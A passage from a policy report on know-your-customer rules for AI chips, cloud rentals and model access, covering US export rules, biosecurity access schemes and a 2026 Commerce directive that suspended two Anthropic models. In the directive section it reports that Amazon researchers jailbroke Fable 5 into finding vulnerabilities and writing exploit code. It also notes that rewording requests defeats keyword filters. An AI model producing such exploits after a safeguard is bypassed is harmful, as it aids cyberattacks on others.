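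Meanwhile, Chinese companies were renting chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of American AI chips after BIS tightened sales to China, as data centres there began supplying computing power to Chinese customers. A 2023 rule already required a licence for chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, wherever the chips were sent. But it did not expressly mention renting, and many companies concluded that they could still rent the restricted chips.

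BIS next applied KYC inside China itself. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that the United States would allow exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, and BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put the decision into effect the following month. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the text of the rule, an application to sell such chips to China gets case-by-case review in place of near-certain refusal, provided the exporter meets several conditions. Three of them concern the people who will use the chips remotely:

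- The exporter must obtain a description of the Chinese buyer's KYC procedures and submit it to BIS. The procedures must keep out military and intelligence users, and others whom the export rules bar.
- The exporter must list the intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, along with users elsewhere whose parent company has its headquarters in one of them.
- If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass model weights trained on them to anyone the application did not name, unless BIS agrees.

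These conditions leave the Chinese buyer to decide who may log in. BIS says it will routinely verify applicants' certifications, but American officials will find it hard to check a list of users in a Shanghai data centre. The conditions have also had little testing. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, and none had shipped. Nvidia later said it had stopped H200 shipments to China. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and screening remote users does little to address any concern about the buyers themselves.

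On 31 May 2026, BIS clarified a narrower point that the abandoned Diffusion Rule had left unclear. Exporters still needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese ultimate parent, even if that company was in a third country (*Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). Sellers therefore had to know who owned the buyer. BIS did not mention people who rent chips from the buyer, and it told genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using chips they already had.

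### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The rule on renting took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement within the government.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone who knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre to have a licence if that data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to what National Law Review calls "covered companies". These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including Russia, Iran and China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China.

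"Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking. To show that it lacked knowledge, the seller must obtain information about the data centre's own KYC checks and be able to give that information to BIS. If the data centre refuses to answer or cannot, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the seller must also warn the buyer that any later switch to a restricted use will need a licence, and that the buyer must follow BIS's KYC guidance.

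Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a licence is also required when someone else uses remote access to train models for a covered company. The rule's one exception based on purpose lets a data centre serve a covered company that uses the chips only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that picks products for online shoppers. The data centre must file a notice with BIS, and the system must not include a generative model.

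### How many chips is 12,000,000?

The threshold is 12,000,000 Total Processing Performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is just under 758 H100s. BIS has not published a conversion, but National Law Review gives the same number of H100s, and also gives 334 as the number of Nvidia's newer B200 chips that would exceed the threshold.

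The count includes only the computing power that goes to covered companies, and the data centre may be much bigger. For example, an imaginary data centre in Japan might have 2,000 H100s and four customers.

| Customer | H100s rented | Counts towards the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| German carmaker | 900 | No |
| Singapore start-up with a parent company in Shanghai | 500 | Yes, because of its parent |
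| Japanese software firm training a model for a Beijing company | 200 | Yes, because the computing is for the Beijing company |
| Japanese games studio, 15 percent owned by an investor in Shenzhen | 300 | Not on these facts |

The covered total is 700 chips, or about 11.1 million TPP, which is below the 12 million threshold. If the start-up rented another 58 chips, the operator would need a licence. The rule's wording suggests that different covered companies count together, and the operator must also add computing at any "linked" data centres that share the work.

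The operator has to look into all four customers to know this. It must check whether any of them is directly or indirectly owned or controlled by people or companies in the listed places. BIS's summary of the rule refers to "any" such ownership, without the 25 percent minimum that banks use. A bank could ignore the games studio's Shenzhen investor, who owns 15 percent, but the operator should identify him, even though his stake alone would not make the studio a covered company. The software firm is harder to screen because its owners are all Japanese and only its contract with the Beijing company reveals the problem. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises companies to ask who signed the contract and who ultimately benefits from the computing.

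The operator must also keep checking who owns its customers. If a Chinese company bought the German carmaker, the carmaker's 900 chips would exceed the threshold on their own, even if the chips and the contract stayed the same. Data centres that were already over the threshold when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Some smaller data centres may also need a licence, because BIS now interprets its 2023 rule as covering rentals where a covered company is the data centre's main user. The operator of a site with 600 H100s that served only one Chinese customer could therefore have been breaking the law for three years.

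The rule covers much smaller customers than Egan and Heim's scheme would. Even at full speed, 758 H100s would need about ten months to perform the 2 × 10²⁵ operations associated with a model like GPT-4, and more than four years to reach the 10²⁶ in Biden's order. But the rule measures capacity, while Egan and Heim would measure accumulated use, so a customer could stay under the rule's threshold by using fewer chips for longer. A Chinese developer that rented 700 H100s for two years could in theory perform over 4 × 10²⁵ operations without bringing the data centre over the threshold, though chips never achieve their theoretical maximum for that long and a developer might not want to wait two years.

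Under Egan and Heim's proposal, providers would report high-risk customers to the government, while a seller under the November rule keeps its evidence in case BIS asks for it. BIS will normally learn a customer's name when somebody applies for a licence, but the rule treats Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil separately because BIS sees a higher risk there that chips will be diverted to restricted buyers. Sellers need a licence to send advanced chips to these countries unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, in which case they must report the parties and end users every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

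Private lenders may end up asking the same questions. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) advises banks that finance data centres to examine the tenants and their ownership, because a project could fail to repay its loan if it is no longer allowed to serve a customer it depends on.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so federal KYC requirements are currently stricter for a data centre in Osaka than for one in Virginia. National Law Review explains that a chip installed in the United States has not been exported, so the rule does not by its terms affect a Chinese company that rents 5,000 H100s in Virginia, although sanctions and other export restrictions may. The 2024 cloud proposal, which applied to foreign customers of American providers, would have covered that company.

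The rule also deals almost entirely with where a customer's owners are. It does not require providers to check whether an American, British or Indian developer intends to train a dangerous model or can keep such a model from being stolen. SB 1047's clause did cover purpose, and Egan and Heim's checks could have enforced safety standards on every large developer. The November rule goes further than either in limiting China's access to computing power, but it does much less to prevent the other harms that supporters of KYC worry about.

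Parts of the rule may lack a legal basis. According to WilmerHale, BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. BIS now says that renting to covered companies already required a licence in some cases. A company challenging the rule could cite both the bureau's earlier advice and its support for the bill. BIS has a stronger legal case for attaching conditions to chips about to be exported, which it has long done, than for regulating a foreign operator that has changed tenants without moving any hardware.

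The rule also relies on sellers to question their own customers closely, which they may be reluctant to do with large ones. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was a major Nvidia customer when it was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents investigated the company for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, four days after the new rule took effect. Nvidia has since announced that some overseas cloud providers will have to verify the location of its chips. That would help to catch smuggling, but it would not show who has logged in to the chips.

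### Bills in Congress

An updated version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. Its supporters hope to attach it to the annual defence bill, and Lau and colleagues report that the leaders of both parties in the House favour adding some restrictions on chips. A statute would settle whether BIS has authority over renting. It would also replace the November rule's case-by-case licences, at least for the most advanced chips, with the kind of blanket ban that Egan and Heim advised against in 2023. Data centres would still have to identify the real customer, because a complete ban is no easier to enforce against a shell company than a threshold is.

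## What would researchers and companies have model developers check?

Egan and Heim would have cloud providers check the customers who rent the most computing power. Model developers know more about what their models can do, so proposals that put the obligation on developers usually base the checks on the model's abilities. The most detailed proposals cover biological AI tools. AI companies and policy institutes writing about AI in general have asked for much less, and several of their recent documents include no customer checks.

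### What would trigger a check?

The earliest proposals covered customer checks in a sentence or two. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) advised organisations to check users before giving them access to any model or dataset that was not fully open. Investigators could then trace misuse to a particular user, and the organisation could limit access for people with worrying attributes.

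*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, applies the idea to AI models with dual-use abilities, which can be used for harm as well as good. A developer would decide which uses justify access to such an ability and then review each applicant. The paper cites the sale of made-to-order DNA, where US guidance recommends that sellers compare orders with known pathogens and verify that the buyer is "a legitimate member of the scientific community".

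Checking only customers who use dangerous capabilities would exempt most customers. BlueDot Impact would require checks only for abilities such as synthetic biology, hacking and weapons manufacture, and would let a developer drop the checks once society had adapted and an ability was no longer dangerous. Banks, by contrast, must identify every account holder.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, compare three indicators of whether a model has dangerous abilities. A developer can calculate training computation before training starts, but newer methods produce more capable models with the same computation, so Toh and Jain would use it only to set a minimum. Benchmark scores become unreliable when the questions have leaked into the training data or when every good model answers them correctly. Tests of whether a model gives real help with biological, chemical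 or computer attacks cost the most but give a regulator the most information, and Toh and Jain would rely mainly on them to identify the models that need the strictest controls.

Heavy use could also trigger a check, since it is the obvious sign of distillation. The US policy group ARI recommended know-your-customer measures in response to DeepSeek's success and the fear of copying. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, suggest further verification for people who send unusually many requests. They would also flag particular tasks, such as using a general-purpose biology tool to request designs related to a dangerous pathogen. Task triggers matter more in biology, because someone planning to poison people may need only a few answers. A developer that waits for such a request before asking who the user is must be able to withhold the answer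 until it has checked.

### Know Your Scientist

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) aims to turn these brief recommendations into a scheme that a company could adopt. The scheme is for "hosts", companies that run biological AI tools on their own computers and give scientists access through an API. It has three parts: institutions vouch for their researchers, software screens the sequences that the tool generates, and the host monitors each user's behaviour over time.

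A researcher applies through a university, hospital, government laboratory or company research department. The institution confirms who she is, what her job is and why she wants the tool. It also checks that she is not on a government exclusion list, such as the Treasury's list of specially designated nationals, the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations or the Commerce Department's Entity List. People convicted under biological weapons laws would also be barred. The tool's host keeps a list of institutions whose confirmation it accepts.

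Each host would decide which institutions to trust, and might look for a biosafety committee, federally funded research that is subject to oversight, or a good record with the host. Its requirements would grow with the risk, from fairly light for a small protein model to strict for a model that designs whole genomes. An independent researcher would need an institution to sponsor her and take responsibility for her conduct. Feldman and colleagues would treat an institution's refusal as a further sign of risk, but a university might refuse simply because it gains nothing by accepting responsibility for a stranger.

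Once a scientist has access, software compares each sequence she generates with those of known pathogens and with databases of sequence functions. The response to a match depends on her stated purpose. If she has said she is developing influenza vaccines, sequences resembling viral proteins are expected, and a reviewer would let her continue. If she has said she is analysing mitochondrial genomes, the same output would not fit that purpose, so the host could withhold it and investigate.

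The third part of the scheme checks for patterns that no single output would reveal, such as repeated flagged results, access at unusual times or from unusual places, or a gradual shift away from the stated research. When enough of these signals accumulate, a person reviews the account. Feldman and colleagues insist that software alone should not suspend anyone.

The main penalty is loss of access, and an institution that repeatedly vouches for people who misuse the tools could lose it for all its staff. Hosts would also share a list of banned users to stop someone rejected by one company from moving to another. US banks can share suspicions about money laundering under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, but competing AI companies would need their own legal basis for sharing the list. The scheme does not require hosts to report suspicious scientists to the government.

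### Why check the user rather than the sequence?

Feldman and colleagues prefer to check people because software is bad at recognising dangerous biology. Users can reword a request to get past a keyword filter. Similarity searches find sequences that resemble known pathogens, but they can miss the new sequences that make design tools useful. Scientists cannot yet reliably predict from a sequence alone whether it will be toxic or cause disease. A host that relied on content filters would therefore have to block many legitimate virologists or let unfamiliar threats through. Checking whether an applicant works at a vaccine laboratory would be easier.

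They add that a design has no effect until someone makes and tests it. This usually takes a laboratory and colleagues, so most legitimate users already belong to an institution that could vouch for them.

But this second argument weakens their case that the scheme would deter lone attackers, which they regard as its main strength. If designs are of little use without a laboratory, the scheme is best at excluding the people least able to use them. Someone inside a laboratory is more dangerous and already has an institution to vouch for them. The screening might miss an insider too, because software cannot flag a new toxin it does not recognise, and the long-term monitoring depends partly on those flags. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that careful insiders are hard to detect and that a government could set up a front institution. They can still argue that a lone attacker might pay a commercial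 laboratory to make a design, and that keeping such people out would do little harm to legitimate science.

They do not report a trial of the scheme. They give no thresholds for the alarms, no estimate of how many innocent scientists would trigger them, and no rules for appeals or for how quickly a host must complete a review. They leave these details to each host. A host could easily test the first part of the scheme by submitting applications from invented researchers and counting how many the institutions approve.

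The main precedent Feldman and colleagues cite is stricter than their own scheme. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls laboratory access to dangerous pathogens and toxins, institutions decide who may handle the materials, but the Justice Department also assesses the individuals. Feldman and colleagues would consider federal vetting only for the riskiest models, and call it the hardest option to carry out. As a milder step, federal agencies could make research grants conditional on institutions checking who uses the tools. The scheme cannot control a tool that people can download, so Feldman and colleagues conclude that developers must not make the tools it covers open source.

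### Risk levels and two kinds of access

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security. They set different conditions for downloading a model and for using it through an API, because a developer can monitor API use and withdraw access, but can do neither once someone has downloaded the model.

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
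|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Covers proteins or genomes from many species, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns a virus used in gene therapy so that it evades existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
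| 4, high | Trained on high-risk pathogen genomes and validated with new experiments on variants | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

Above level 1, using a model through an API would require the same checks as downloading a model one level lower. Developers would assign each model's level themselves, ideally with help from biosecurity experts. They would consider how much the model could help someone make a pathogen or toxin more harmful, and whether it was trained on new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms.

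Carter and Butchello offer the following checks as examples rather than requirements. A user could show that she is identifiable and legitimate with a working email address or telephone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. To show a reason for access, she might also have a video call or present government identification, and point to publications or conference talks. For a specific project, the developer might examine grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans.

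Suppose a doctoral student in Nairobi wants to use the gene-therapy model. Her university email address might be enough for the API. To download the model, she would have to prove her identity and show that she belonged to the scientific community. Her professor could probably show this with a list of publications, but she might have none yet and would have to rely on a convincing explanation. Several of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed warned that tests of legitimacy favour established, well-funded institutions, particularly over those in poorer countries. One wanted a person rather than software to make the decision.

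DNA sellers ask customers for more when an order resembles a pathogen, sometimes including signed approval from a biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello would have AI developers ask for less because an AI tool supplies only a design. They also think an API can widen access, since scientists can use it without expensive computers or much technical skill. A few interviewees added that basic checks might keep out other AI systems as well as people.

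These checks would cost money. A university laboratory with high staff turnover might struggle to maintain even a simple registration system, and at levels 3 and 4 staff would have to make harder judgements. Shared platforms could do this work for many developers, but they would be expensive, and foreign scientists might not trust one run by the US government. One interviewee said some scientists might not want to identify themselves in case their research interests made them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

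The framework draws on six case studies, interviews with 15 other people and a workshop in September 2025. These are good sources on what developers would tolerate, but they do not show how much misuse the checks would prevent. Most scientific journals also want authors to make their tools openly available, which will be hard to reconcile with controlled access.

### One tier for every AI system

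Toh and Jain propose three tiers that cover every kind of AI system. Tier 1 contains systems for learning, which anyone could download and use anonymously. Tier 2 contains systems for research and business, with registration, identity checks and usage monitoring that become stricter as capability rises. Tier 3 contains the most capable systems, which would be available only to vetted organisations for approved purposes, with full logging and no public downloads.

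They assess a system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. The highest result determines the tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A hypothetical bookkeeping agent works unsupervised for days and pays a small firm's bills. Its capability might put it in Tier 2 and its field in Tier 1, but its autonomy would push it towards Tier 3. Toh and Jain put any system offered for autonomous operation in Tier 3 or higher, so the agent would be in Tier 3 and the firm would need vetting to use it.

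They also represent the breadth of access as a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that anyone may download the system anonymously. The highest permitted value falls as capability, autonomy or the stakes of the field increase, and rises with demonstrated safety. But they give no values or formula for this limit, and their graphs are illustrations rather than measurements, so two regulators could follow the same mathematics and reach different decisions about the same system.

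The three schemes would treat a small protein language model trained on sequences from many species quite differently. Feldman and colleagues would still ask an institution to vouch for the user, though the host might not be strict about which one. Carter and Butchello would probably let anyone use the model through an API but require an institutional affiliation to download it. Toh and Jain would place it above a general-purpose system of equal ability if its work counted as biological design, which they list as a high-consequence field. Carter and Butchello make the finest distinctions because they ask what each biological tool could do.

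Toh and Jain give the strongest answer to who should decide a system's tier. They want independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, to certify it and an international standards body to publish the criteria. Developers who chose their own tiers would have a commercial reason to pick lower ones. But Toh and Jain are vague about how to verify a customer, and their proposal doesn't require anyone to report a customer to the authorities.

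Taken literally, Tier 3 would also end ordinary subscriptions to the most capable chatbots, so someone who wanted help with a tax return would have to use a weaker model. A capability check like the one BlueDot Impact describes would affect far fewer people, because the developer could block dangerous abilities and leave the rest of the model open. Toh and Jain concede that restricting the best systems would concentrate power, but hope that broad access to Tier 2 would limit the damage.

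### What have companies and policy institutes asked for?

Microsoft borrowed the banking phrase "know your customer" in its 2023 blueprint for governing AI, which called on companies to know their cloud, their customers and their content. The duty to check customers would apply to whichever company deals with them directly, whether the model developer, the maker of an application or the cloud operator. "Content" referred to labelling AI-made material so that the public could recognise it.

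OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) has no such clause. It asks Congress to require safety evaluations, published safety frameworks, annual audits, protections for model weights and whistleblowers, and reports of "critical safety incidents". A developer might choose identity checks as a safeguard for a risky model, and OpenAI has its own programmes for vetting some users, but the blueprint would not require such checks. OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks, so a state that required customer checks for those risks might no longer be able to enforce them.

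The incident reports are the blueprint's closest equivalent to a bank's suspicious activity reports. They would cover dangerous model behaviour and unauthorised access to weights, but OpenAI does not mention reporting suspicious customers. Khan (2026), commenting on the blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that the reporting duty also needs a definition of a reportable incident, a deadline, a named recipient and rules on confidentiality. She warns that the definition could take years, since the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable cyber incident four years after Congress passed a law requiring such reports.

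OpenAI also asks for legal certainty that developers may share threat intelligence. Khan points out that existing protections for sharing cybersecurity information typically cover narrow technical facts about attacks. The shared list of banned users that Feldman and colleagues propose would go further because it would name people and could exclude them from an entire market.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino, in May 2026, after Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model too dangerous to release publicly. None of the memo's ten recommendations would have model developers check their customers. The memo recommends that federal agencies give AI agents identifiers, but these would track software on the government's own networks. It also recommends standards for detecting misuse and an exchange through which major model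 and cloud companies would detect and disrupt hostile cyber agents. Companies could follow both of these recommendations without knowing any customer's legal name.

*Check Before Launch*, a memo published in August by another think tank, Third Way, calls for "vetting" of models by the government or licensed auditors before release (Sexton, 2026). It does not propose checks on the people who use the models. The closest it comes is suggesting that trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get access to new models first.

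Someone would have to decide who counts as a trusted defender, and Sexton gives no criteria. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) examines the idea in more detail, including one approach that sorts users into detailed tiers and another that gives certain defenders privileged access. Both depend on knowing who the users are, but the paper leaves specific know-your-customer criteria to future research. The hospital-security firm described earlier would presumably want to count as a defender, but neither document explains how a developer could assess its claim.

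### How do the proposals compare with the bank rules?

| Proposal | Trigger | Check on the customer | Monitoring | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | Access to harmful abilities | Identity, intended use and evidence of responsible use | Requests and answers | Suspicious activity reports to law enforcement |
| Feldman and colleagues | Access to a hosted biological tool | Institution vouches for the user; government exclusion lists | Generated sequences and behaviour over time | List of banned users shared among hosts |
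| Carter and Butchello | The tool's risk level and the type of access | From an email address up to project documents | Requests through the API | Some participants suggested a link to law enforcement |
| Toh and Jain | The system's tier | Identity in higher Tier 2; vetted organisations in Tier 3 | Usage records | None |
| OpenAI | None for customers | None | None of customers | Safety incidents, with no named recipient |
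| Rosen and Covino | None for customers | None | Standards for detecting misuse | Exchange among companies about hostile agents |
| Sexton | Release of a frontier model | None | Continuing review of the model | None about customers |

BlueDot Impact copies the bank procedure most closely, because it alone includes a suspicious activity report. Only Feldman and colleagues copy the screening of customers against sanctions lists.

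None of the proposals adopts the duty to identify beneficial owners. A small biotechnology company with a real laboratory, a grant and a plausible project could pass even Carter and Butchello's strictest checks without anyone asking who owned it. This is a serious omission if the aim is to keep out foreign governments or the laboratories behind proxy services. Feldman and colleagues mention that banks can sometimes identify the owners behind complex ownership structures, but they do not propose requiring hosts or institutions to do so.

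The proposals also omit the fixed rules that make a bank's duties enforceable. None sets the minimum information a developer must collect from every covered customer, or requires an automatic report above a fixed amount of use, as banks must make for large cash transactions. Even BlueDot Impact's proposal sets no deadline for suspicious activity reports and does not forbid the company to tell the customer about one. None of the proposals specifies how long a developer should keep its records.

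Banks must also have someone independent test their compliance programme. The annual audits OpenAI proposes would examine whether a developer followed its safety framework, and the regulator Toh and Jain propose would audit the evidence for a system's tier. None of the proposals would require an outsider to test whether the customer checks worked.

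## What do governments require of model developers, and what have they proposed?

Governments have mostly left model developers to decide how much they learn about their customers. China is the clearest exception, because its rules require AI service providers to verify their users' identities. The United States has no comparable law, but for 18 days in June 2026 it barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its two newest models without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched the models off for everyone.

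### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Anthropic says the model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against such use, and made Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, available to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

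Three days later Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on a single company, privately and with immediate effect.

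Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called the flaw grave and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both this account and Anthropic's, in which a tester had found a narrow trick that revealed a few minor vulnerabilities. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence and that other public models could do the same work. It later reported that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

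Anthropic ran those tests itself, and the government has not published its own evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

Whoever was right about the flaw, restricting foreigners was an odd remedy, because the trick would have worked for anyone who knew it. Under the letter, an American criminal could have kept his account, while an engineer defending a hospital in Toronto would have lost access.

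### Why Anthropic could not sort its users

Anthropic had no records of its users' nationality when the directive arrived. The company wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the directive took effect immediately and that Anthropic "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Anthropic could not have collected the records quickly either. It described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Checking documents from 200 million of them, at a rate of a million people a day, would have taken 200 days.

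A passport also would not always have shown whether the restriction applied. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the export rules' definition of a foreign national leaves out lawful residents of the United States. Rozenshtein also reads the rules as exempting lawful permanent residents, although Tech Jacks Solutions' *Reports of Identity Checks and Nationality Controls on Fable 5 Are Unconfirmed* (2026) states that the restriction included green-card holders. If green-card holders were exempt, the Canadian founder of the hospital-security firm could have kept using Fable 5 with a green card, but not if she was in Ohio on a work visa. Her passport would be the same in both cases, so Anthropic would have needed her immigration papers.

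Business accounts would have made this harder, because the founder's firm is American but its foreign employees would still have needed a licence. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised companies to work out which foreign employees, contractors and affiliates could reach the models, including through in-house tools and automated agents that call the API. A software company that had built Fable 5 into its product would have had to ask its own clients the same questions.

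### How access came back

Access returned in stages, and the government never required Anthropic to check the nationality of ordinary users.

| Date in 2026 | Customers who could use Fable 5 | Customers who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | None | None |
| 26 June | None | US organisations on a government list |
| 1 July | The general public | US organisations on the list, while Anthropic sought approval for more |

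On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex to a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as also covering the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". In effect, the government stopped asking about individuals' nationality and started approving their employers. This resembles Feldman and colleagues' proposal that universities vouch for scientists, except that the government chose the institutions. Anthropic did not have to check passports, but a self-employed foreign security researcher had no employer through which to qualify for access.

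Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the commitments Anthropic made in return: to detect and address security risks proactively, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Commerce may reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

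Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. It says the classifier does so in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It promised to give the government earlier access to new models for testing and to warn it promptly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. None of these terms included checking users' identities.

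Anthropic updated its privacy policy on 8 June to say that it might ask some users to verify their age or identity, and some people speculated that it would use these checks to admit only Americans. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* quotes an Anthropic engineer who called the change "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout", and the company had announced its plans for age checks months before the directive. Tech Jacks Solutions reported that Fable 5 had returned around 18 June with identity checks and nationality controls, but withdrew the claim on 22 June, when both models were still unavailable.

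The promise to report malicious activity is the closest that a US model developer has publicly come to a bank's duty to file suspicious activity reports. But Sobhan's list includes no deadline for the reports and no particular agency to receive them. Anthropic's own description of the arrangement refers to patterns of misuse and advance copies of its threat reports, which don't have to name any customer.

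### Is answering a foreigner's question an export?

If giving a foreigner access to a model counts as an export, any American developer could have to find out which of its users are foreign. The export rules treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". This rule fits a foreign Anthropic employee who handles the model's weights better than it fits a customer, who receives only an answer while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

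BIS had taken the narrower view for years. Mayer Brown cites three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using cloud software remotely is not an export if it involves no transfer of technology or source code. According to the Harvard essay, BIS also said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release of it.

Commerce could reply that a customer who asks enough questions can distill the model, and Anthropic's accusations against Chinese laboratories would support that argument. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code to the source code, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. The comparison is persuasive as a reading of the rules, but it does not address the practical concern, since the Chinese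 laboratories apparently found distillation worthwhile.

Rozenshtein suggests another route for the government. The export rules define technology to include information "necessary" for developing or using a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a tool for cyberattacks might be an export. On this theory, a developer would need to know a user's nationality only when a request involved a controlled subject. But Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not mention particular answers.

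The letter's stated grounds were also narrower than its effect. It cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against supplying military-intelligence users in a group of countries that includes China and Russia. That rule is hard to apply to every foreigner. Rozenshtein, writing before Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, thought the legal framework was at least plausible. Mayer Brown and the Harvard essay, which drew on the letter's text, were more doubtful.

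No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive but dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that Congress set for controls on emerging technologies, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later told the House committee that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters did not need one.

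Commerce could therefore send another developer a similar letter at any time. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the procedure in President Trump's executive order of 2 June. That order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use. OpenAI did not receive a published directive, but it first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the administration had approved, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

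Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could make its controls more predictable by publishing a temporary entry on its control list that describes the technical features of the models that concern it. Every developer would then know whether its model was covered and could decide in advance whether to build a system for checking nationality. Without that notice, the sensible precaution is to collect information about every user in case a letter arrives, which would spread identity checks much further than the government has asked for.

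### China's real-name rules

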